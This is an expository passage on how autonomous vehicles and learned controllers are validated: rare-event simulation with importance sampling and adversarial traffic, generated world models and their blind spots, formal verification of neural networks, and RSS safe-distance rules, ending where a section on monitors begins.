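The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive to new software. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the software does, which Waymo compares to "stepping into a video replay". If the new software brakes where the recorded car did not, the vehicle behind drives into it, and the simulation shows a crash that a real driver might have avoided. A replay can also hide a fault, because a pedestrian who stepped back in the recording will step back again even if the new software fails to slow down.

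In closed-loop simulation, the software's actions change its later sensor inputs, and the surrounding traffic reacts. Some tests close only part of the loop. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a generative model generated new camera images as the tested car left its recorded path, but the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Each run began only 1.2 seconds before the event of interest, which gave the simulation little time to diverge from the recording.

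### Making rare crashes common

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases, or once per million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 10%.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous cases more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If a dangerous cut-in happens on one in 100,000 real trips but the simulator produces it on half of all trips, each resulting crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash.

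| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trips simulated | 100 million | 2,000 |
| Trips with a dangerous cut-in | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Estimated crashes per trip | 100 / 100 million = 1 in a million | (100 × 0.00002) / 2,000 = 1 in a million |

In general, the tester draws each scenario x from an altered distribution q instead of the true distribution P, and gives it the weight W(x) = P(x)/q(x). After n runs, the estimated crash rate is

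(1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) c(xᵢ), where c(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

This estimate is *unbiased* as long as q gives some probability to every scenario in which the car could crash. That means its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true rate. Every individual result can still be wrong. Suppose the car also crashes on one in a million trips without a cut-in, for a reason nobody suspected, so the true rate is two per million. The test includes only 1,000 trips without a cut-in. In 999 tests out of 1,000, this crash doesn't happen, and the tester reports about one per million. In the remaining test it happens once, with a weight of 2, and the tester reports about 1,000 per million.

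A thousand trips without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only those unsuspected dangers that cause more than about three crashes per thousand trips. Importance sampling therefore greatly speeds up measuring the dangers the tester has targeted, but barely helps measure the others.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a way to choose the targets automatically. A statistical model uses early runs to estimate where safe behaviour gives way to failure. The tester then takes some runs from that region and the rest from normal conditions, a "defensive mixture" that limits the effect of errors in the model. The underlying paper, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), derives an upper limit on the failure rate that is valid after a finite number of runs.

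DNV, which works on safety assurance, notes that this limit still depends on how well the simulator matches the real system and on the assumed operating conditions. If real drivers cut in five times as often as in the model, the car in the example has five cut-in crashes per million trips instead of one. The 2,000 runs would not reveal this, because the true frequency affects only the weights.

### Dense reinforcement learning

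Real traffic is harder than this example because many vehicles make many decisions on each trip, and the trip's weight is the product of one ratio per decision. If each of 100 ratios differs from 1 by 10%, the product can be anywhere from 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few very large weights can dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, avoid this by leaving nearly all the traffic natural, which keeps most of the ratios at exactly 1. Only selected vehicles, at selected moments, make hostile moves such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of each move, which it learns by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error guided by a reward. The reward penalises crashes that carry large weights, because large weights make the estimate erratic.

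The curse of rarity makes this network hard to train, because most moments in traffic contain no information about how to cause crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the moments when no crash is likely within about a second and join up the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". In a preliminary task, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and had to make that car crash. The deletions removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task from the remaining steps, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

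The main experiments measured how many test runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary runs needed | Accelerated runs needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
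| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles. The speed-ups are measured in test runs and don't include the work of training the hostile traffic.

Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary simulations of the two-lane highway as a check. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the hostile traffic, but after weighting, the overall crash rate and the mix of crash types and severities agreed with the ordinary runs. This largely answers the worry about unsuspected dangers for this car on this simulated road, but the check required the many ordinary simulations that the method is meant to avoid.

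Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the accelerated test, itself a simulation, agrees on average with the simulation of natural traffic they built from driving data. The natural-traffic simulation varies the road layout and other vehicles' movements but not the weather, so it can't include a flood.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another approach breaks a one-in-a-million failure into six steps of one in ten. The tester simulates ordinary conditions, keeps the tenth of the runs that came closest to failing, generates variations of them, and keeps the worst tenth again. After six rounds, the probability of failure is the product of the fractions:

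P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | level 5)

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) refines this idea by replacing the hard cut-offs with a pull towards failure that grows each round. The method uses the slope of a safety score to find worse conditions. It also uses a normalising flow, the kind of model that Jiang's team at Waymo used to score rareness, to reshape the conditions so that successive rounds overlap more. The number of runs needed for a given precision then grows with the square of the logarithm of the failure rate. Measuring a rate of 10⁻⁸ would take about four times as many runs as measuring a rate of 10⁻⁴, whereas ordinary sampling would need 10,000 times as many.

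They compared the two methods with equal numbers of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000:

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Typical error, ordinary sampling | Typical error, neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts of wind | 2.3 | 105% | 10% |
| Controller driving a toy car up a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 31% |
| AttentionAgentRacer, a racing program | about 2.5 | 104% | 48% |
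| WorldModelRacer, a racing program | about 1 | 98% | 35% |

The two racing programs had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but one had disastrous runs more than twice as often as the other. The hill-climbing controller was mathematically proven to succeed from a standing start anywhere within a given range. All of its failures here came from adding a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover.

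Sinha and colleagues assume that the tester knows how probable each set of conditions is, so all failures are "in the modeled domain by definition". They suggest separate methods for detecting when the real world departs from the model.

### Checking simulated traffic against crash records

Ordinary driving recordings contain too few crashes to show how often people make dangerous mistakes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore start with traffic modelled on real driving and add human error. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and other conflicts. The team then repeatedly adjusts the frequency of each kind of error until the mix of simulated crashes is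 close to the real one.

*Part II* (2026) simulates Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The agreement is impressive but partly built in, because the adjustment is designed to reproduce real crash frequencies. The evidence would be stronger if a simulator adjusted to one city's crashes could predict another's.

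In this traffic, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. Even if the simulator were off by a factor of ten, Autoware would still crash about a hundred times as often as people. But to show that a car is 20% safer than people, a developer needs a simulator whose error is well below 20%.

The roughly 3,500 simulated laps also revealed failures that nobody had written into a scenario. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck while planning a new path around a vehicle that had edged in. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a test with a few fixed positions could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in an intersection for a vehicle that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.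 The testers had not known about this limitation, although Autoware's manual already listed it.

*TeraSim* (2025), the paper on the simulator behind these tests, presents such discoveries as a main advantage of traffic that adapts to each car. The roundabout case supports that claim for new arrangements of familiar vehicles, but not for unfamiliar objects, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it. The test therefore could not show whether Autoware would mistake floodwater for wet asphalt.

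Another limit is that the simulator estimates which hostile moves are dangerous by using a model of human driving in place of the tested car. It therefore mostly produces situations that would endanger a human driver, and tests less for faults that only software would have, such as stopping abruptly beside an odd shadow.

### Automatic searches on a commercial truck

Autoware crashes so often that finding its failures is fairly easy. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, whose failures are harder to find. In the scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary runs, while a simple textbook driving model crashed in 40% of its runs.

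The team then tried two search methods. *Adaptive stress testing* trains an agent to choose the position errors and rewards it for causing collisions through errors that are as likely as possible. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* generates sets of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the generator on those, and repeats.

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
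|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The method that needed less computation was less informative than its collision rate suggests. Its collisions were mostly similar and required errors much less likely than those the diffusion method used. The diffusion method found more varied failures, with errors about as likely as those in ordinary runs. Of its nine collisions, four were physically impossible to avoid by braking and five were the planner's fault.

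These searches show that failures exist, but not how often they would happen on a road. Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution of sensor errors rather than measuring the truck's real ones. They meant it as an upper bound, so a sensor that meets the requirement should do no worse. Their search covered only position errors for one nearby vehicle in one kind of manoeuvre.

### Generated worlds

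In a conventional simulator, engineers or artists have to build every object. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change, and can generate scenes that nobody built. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further on driving and taught it to produce laser-scanner (lidar) data as well as camera images.

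Engineers can specify a scene in three ways. They can set the car's actions, for example to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Or they can describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

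Simulation can show a car events that its fleet has never encountered, such as a flood. Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, a raging fire, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, a tumbleweed the size of a car, and a cul-de-sac completely under floodwater with furniture floating in it. A fleet might drive for decades without recording some of these.

It is harder to tell whether the car learns the right thing from it. Waymo describes the results as "hyper-realistic", but its announcement includes no measurements of their fidelity. The lidar data need checking most. Genie 3 may have learned what floods look like from video, but video contains no lidar, so Waymo had to train it further to relate the two. For something the fleet has never scanned, the model has to extrapolate that relationship. If the laser returns from real floodwater differ from the generated ones,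 the car could learn to recognise floods as they appear in the simulator rather than as they appear on the road.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a comparable system in much more detail, and NVIDIA has released its code and weights. The system produces only camera images. NVIDIA started with a general video model and trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving. An engineer supplies a starting image, a text description, and a map with boxes for the other road users, and the model generates the next frames as the car drives.

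At first, when engineers added an unusual object to the starting image without a matching box on the map, the two inputs contradicted each other, and the object often became distorted or moved inconsistently. NVIDIA trained another version with some of the boxes randomly removed, so that it learned to continue generating objects from the images alone. The new version's examples look plausible, but NVIDIA reports no measurement of how accurately the objects move.

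Image quality also declines during a run. NVIDIA measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real video, where lower is better. Over a 20-second drive, this distance rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five. With an earlier training method, it reached 409.

To test whether OmniDreams evaluates driving software correctly, NVIDIA ran four driving models through 501 scenes, both in OmniDreams and in a simulator that reconstructs each scene from recordings. Both simulators ranked the models in the same order by total collisions and departures from the road. This agreement is weak evidence, because three of the four were the same model with four, two and one cameras, and most people would have guessed their order. NVIDIA counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path, where the reconstruction is most reliable. The comparison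 involved no new real drives and provides little evidence about rare inputs such as elephants.

*Beyond the Benchmark* compared a generated world with real images. Given real and regenerated versions of the same frames, the planner chose paths whose endpoints four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and it made the same decision to go or stop in 99.0% of frames. These are good results, but because the check needs real images for comparison, it can only cover scenes that a camera has already recorded.

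### The crashes that don't happen

Ordinary driving data contains very few crashes, so a world model trained on it may not simulate them accurately. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that such models can produce convincing video in which an impending collision turns into something harmless. For example, a simulated car might drive towards a pedestrian who then drifts out of the way. The usual measures of video quality don't detect this error, because the video looks fine.

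This is direct evidence that a simulator's errors can be largest where it has the least data, and here the error understates the danger. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can lead developers to underestimate or overestimate safety. A simulator that removes crashes would make reckless software look safe, and software trained in it could learn that other people always get out of the way.

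The same study found a partial remedy. The researchers trained a model on videos of real accidents as well as routine driving, and it learned to predict dangerous outcomes. Using the model to compare possible actions led to better choices on a set of difficult driving scenes. The model is still too slow to run on a real car, and the remedy requires collecting more data on crashes.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a simulator that also uses real accidents. It looks up crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users through four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, reacting, and colliding or not. This should make their behaviour more human than that of a vehicle steered simply to cause a crash. It also ties the simulator more closely to the kinds of crash already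 on record.

Other weaknesses appear when the generated world has to respond to driving software for more than a moment. *HelloWorld* (2026) explains that the software reacts to generated images while the world model builds on its own earlier output, so both move further from anything in the recordings. *WorldLens* (2025) tested several world models by having a planner drive inside them. The planner did well in open-loop tests, but in closed-loop tests it completed only a small part of its routes and often crashed or left the road. The NVIDIA results suggest that systems have improved since then, but according to *VehDyn* (2026), researchers have hardly measured whether cars in generated video accelerate, brake and turn like real ones. A small error in braking distance can determine whether a simulated crash happens.

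### Training in simulation

Robotics researchers faced the gap between simulation and reality earlier, and one of their main answers was *domain randomisation*. If nobody knows the exact friction between a robot's fingers and an object, the simulator varies it from run to run, along with the lighting, weights and delays. The robot has to learn a way of moving that works across the whole range, which hopefully includes the real value. In 2019, OpenAI used this approach in simulation to train a robot hand that could then manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

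Randomising a simulator's parameters doesn't help if its equations are wrong. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), most simulators treat touching objects as rigid and use a simple law of friction, assumptions that differ considerably from how real objects bend, slip and touch at several points. A robot trained with a thousand friction values under that law may still be unprepared for a soft object. Similarly, an engineer can simulate driving through any depth of water, but if the simulator leaves out the loss of grip, the driving system won't learn about it at any depth.

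Simulation has a clear advantage over recordings for training. Recordings of competent drivers rarely show how to recover from a bad position, but a simulator can put the car in bad positions thousands of times and let it learn by trial and error. This requires only a reasonably accurate model of ordinary roads.

The evidence that training on generated rare events makes real cars safer is much weaker. NVIDIA turned OmniDreams itself into a driving model, which collided in 4.2% of test scenes, compared with 6.9% for an earlier model five times its size, but these tests were also simulated. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* provides a more direct sign of transfer. Its model's ability to predict dangerous outcomes carried over to new real-world observations of pedestrians crossing, though the model was not driving. Waymo says that simulated rare events prepare its cars for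 real ones, but its announcement doesn't compare cars trained with and without them.

### Events nobody put in

The Autoware tests show that simulation can reveal unanticipated events when the simulator already contains the elements that make them up. World models add many more elements, since their training videos include things that no engineer would think to list. A language model could write the scene descriptions, so people wouldn't have to think of unusual scenes, such as one with an elephant, themselves.

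Someone or something must decide what the car should have done in a generated scene, which, unlike a recording, doesn't show what a human driver did. Waymo uses an automated "Critic" that checks for bad driving both on the road and in simulation. This works well for collisions and broken traffic laws. It is less clear how the Critic would evaluate a car that drives slowly into generated floodwater, unless it is already designed to treat the water as dangerous.

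Simulation also doesn't measure how often the generated scenes occur in reality. A developer can discover that a car fails in 30% of simulated floods, but needs a separate estimate of how often the car will meet a flood to calculate its failure rate on the road. For events that nobody has recorded, such an estimate is mostly a guess. Simulation can therefore be useful for finding and fixing faults long before it can be used to estimate the remaining risk.

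A company with a large fleet could measure how much its simulator leaves out. Whenever its cars encountered a new kind of surprise, engineers could check whether the simulator had already produced something similar and, if so, whether the car behaved the same way in both. The share of surprises the simulator had missed would estimate this gap directly, much as the missing mass does for recordings. Dashcam videos from other drivers could extend the test to events the company's fleet has never encountered.

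## Proofs about learned systems

Unlike a test, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has seen, if they belong to an exactly defined set. It gives no assurance about inputs outside that set, such as the tiny starting speeds at which the hill-climbing controller in the previous section failed.

### Bounding a tiny network

Many neural networks consist largely of *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method with a network that has one input, x, and two such units. Their equations for it amount to

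y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. There are three ways to try:

1. **Intervals.** Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property. It allows for both units producing 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.
2. **Splitting.** If x is negative or zero, the first unit produces 0 and the second at most 1. If x is positive, it is the other way round. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.
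3. **Linear bounds.** Over this range, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the engineer adds the two bounds, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, with no need to split.

Either of the last two arguments covers infinitely many inputs in a few lines. Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks, because each unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, their program often needed to split only about 10% of the units before the bounds settled the rest.

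### Collision advice for drones

The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers were considering replacing with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

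| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| No "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Six properties, each about one particular situation | 1 each | Four proved, one violated, one no answer |

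The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn after the other aircraft is far away. The violations revealed a fault in the engineers' description of good behaviour, which is useful to know but doesn't make the aircraft safer.

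Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice at one moment. Proving them all would not show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and what advice comes next.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have compared verification programs every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days to check, and now limits each to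 about two minutes.

A few of the benchmarks show the range of sizes and properties:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that one proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One photograph, with every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | One view, with the camera moved by, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
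| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with anything from a single pixel to the whole image slightly changed |

The 94% success rate applies to problems that researchers picked for the competition, often after removing the very easy ones, so it should not be read as the chance of verifying any given carmaker's network.

For rare inputs, the last column matters more than the size of the networks. An ACAS Xu proof covers a whole range of physical situations, possibly including some that no aircraft has ever been in. A typical proof about an image classifier covers only images nearly identical to one existing photograph. If that photograph shows a dry road, the proof covers a vast number of images of the same dry road but none of a flood.

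Even this limited guarantee lowers accuracy. One benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, one of these networks classified 57% of small test photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer stable for only 35%. With changes of up to 2/255, the figures for a similar network were 84% and 66%.

Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-place program and one from the winner. The true numbers could be higher, because the organisers can detect a false proof only when another program finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Many verifiers also prove results for exact arithmetic, whereas the computer running the network rounds its numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

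### A controller and its camera

To prove that a moving car or aircraft stays safe, engineers have to analyse the controller together with its surroundings (the closed loop). Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for TaxiNet, a network used to keep a taxiing aircraft near the middle of the runway. TaxiNet uses a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

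The camera is the hard part, because nobody can write down which of all possible images look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generative model to stand in for it. Given a position, a heading and two extra numbers, the model produces an image. The extra numbers account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the model to TaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs in place of 128 pixels. The proof then goes as follows:

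1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle that any image from the model could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Work backwards from the cells that lie off the runway. A starting cell is safe if no chain of steps leads from it to one of those.

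The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The cells without a proof are mostly near the edge of the runway with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

This is a much stronger result than a set of successful simulated runs, but it depends on the generative model being able to produce every image the real camera might. The model learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how closely it could match each of those images, which is a sensible check but doesn't cover snow or a second aircraft on the runway. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers after finding odd-looking images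 at the extremes, so the proof doesn't cover those images either. The equations of motion assume a constant speed and no skidding.

The images are also tiny. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof feasible, including shrinking 200 × 360 pixel colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale and replacing the original generative model with a smaller one.

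*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests its method on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, using greyscale camera images of 32 × 32 pixels. The car's possible distances and speeds are divided into 10,000 cells. An earlier method left 38% of the cells undecided. The new one decided all 10,000 in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding at least one failure in each of the other 3,464. The network isn't to blame for most of those failures, because in roughly 31% of the grid the car is too close and too fast to stop even at full braking, about 7.9 m/s² in this model.

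For colour images, they replaced the generative model with one whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. An engineer can then tell which conditions a proof covers, which was impossible with TaxiNet's two unexplained numbers. This version has decided more than 80% of the cells so far, using a fairly simple perception network. A larger network with attention, the mechanism behind most modern language and vision models, estimated distances more than twice as accurately. But in about ten hours of computing, the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with that network, compared with 120 for the simple one. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

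Akinwande and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee that their model matches the camera it replaces. They also used only simulated images, so any errors in the simulator carry over into the proof.

### A provably safe distance

Developers can also prove properties of the rules for acting on the perception network's output, without proving anything about the network itself. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the best-known set of such driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which was developed at Mobileye. RSS states five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

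For the first rule, the worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes fairly gently. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here a_accel is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, a_min is the least braking it will then apply, and a_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

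Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the three rates are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². Then:

- The rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres in the response time, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating.
- It is now moving at 21 m/s and needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
- The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about a two-second gap.

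If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, by limiting its acceleration and then braking. The gap was safe until that moment, so the response is enough to avoid a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next time it shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that the rules break safety down into conditions that can be checked. They don't tell a car how to drive, so a neural network can choose the manoeuvre while a few lines of ordinary code check the distance during operation.

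The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than expected. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car could need another 5 metres and would hit it at up to 23 km/h. If a developer assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the safe distance would be 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that cars this cautious would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set the values.

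The guarantee also gives no protection if the car doesn't detect the vehicle in front, because the software then has no distance to check. The car could drive into a stationary truck without its software detecting that it had broken a rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, using statistics. They aim for one fatal error per billion hours and argue that about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to validate the sensing, provided at least two independent subsystems can detect every object. If each subsystem misses something dangerous once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The recordings therefore only need to be long enough to measure the failure rate of each subsystem. But independence is doubtful for the inputs that are hardest to collect. The camera and the laser scanner may both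 miss a strange object or a sheet of floodwater, and a developer can't show otherwise without recordings of such events.

### Writing the specification

To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, a developer would first need an exact definition of the images that contain one. Nobody can write that definition in terms of pixels, and if anyone could, a learned detector would hardly be necessary. The developer would also have to list every assumption about the road that the proof depends on, and an open environment will eventually break an assumption that nobody thought to list. RSS, for example, has no rule about standing water.

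*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems safety guarantees built from three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification within the model. For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules, and the model would include other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. Monitors would check the model's assumptions while the car was driving and switch to a backup with fewer rules if an assumption failed.

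One answer to the pedestrian objection is to specify the behaviour of the whole car. "Do not hit anything" is much easier to state than "recognise every pedestrian", because it concerns positions and speeds. This makes the braking proofs possible, but it moves the difficulty into the world model, which now has to describe what a camera would see when a pedestrian is there.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest writing the specification in logic but letting neural networks define the concepts that people can't. The proof would then be only as reliable as those networks. If the network that defines "pedestrian" had the same trouble with bright yellow clothing that Koopman's team found, a car could satisfy its specification while hitting someone in a yellow raincoat.

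One reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per time step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is correct, but a useful guarantee requires an extremely accurate model. A car that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour, so with an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for an hour's drive is only 93%. Guaranteeing at most one failure per billion hours would require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁴. Many errors in the model would be harmless, so the car could be far safer than the guarantee, but a developer would need other evidence to show it. Developers would also have to estimate ε from observation, which brings back the problem of measuring very rare events.

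Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. I find this partly convincing. Once "the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s²" is written down, engineers can look for exceptions and regulators can argue about the number, which they can't do with an assumption implicit in training data. But writing down the known assumptions doesn't reveal the missing ones. Koopman and Widen criticise ISO 21448 for presuming complete enough specifications before deployment, and their criticism applies even more strongly here, because a gap undermines a proof more than it does a test programme.

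### Cheaper proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that formal guarantees required a lot of specialised work even for fairly simple software, and expected AI to take over much of it. That prediction now looks good. By 2026, AI systems could find difficult mathematical proofs and write them in a form a computer can check. The checker can be a program of a few hundred lines, so nobody has to trust or even understand the AI that found the proof.

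Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write a neural network verifier called Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the VNN-COMP verification competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. The university's older program, nnenum, solved 1,378 but entered about half as many benchmarks. One of the researchers, Stanley Bak, is also an organiser of the competition and has worked on verifiers for years, so this is evidence of what AI can do for an expert, and a beginner might do less well.

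Even with cheaper labour, proofs about networks can require a lot of computing, because they often consist of a huge number of small cases with no elegant argument behind them. The attention networks in the braking study remained slow to verify. AI may find better verification algorithms, or write ordinary code that can replace a network and is easier to prove correct.

Writing the specification is harder to automate, although AI can help with that too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it propose specifications, criticise them and look for situations where two candidates conflict. The ACAS Xu engineers learned from 35 counterexamples that one of their properties didn't express what they wanted, and an AI could produce such examples before anyone builds the system. It could also suggest adding standing water to the list of hazards, but a proof about flooded roads would still depend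 on the car's estimate of the water's depth, which engineers can check only by measuring.

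## Tests of monitors and fallback behaviour

A car can stop before a flooded underpass without recognising the flood, but it needs an early enough warning that something is wrong and a safe action to take. Either can fail even when the other works.

### How a detector scores an input

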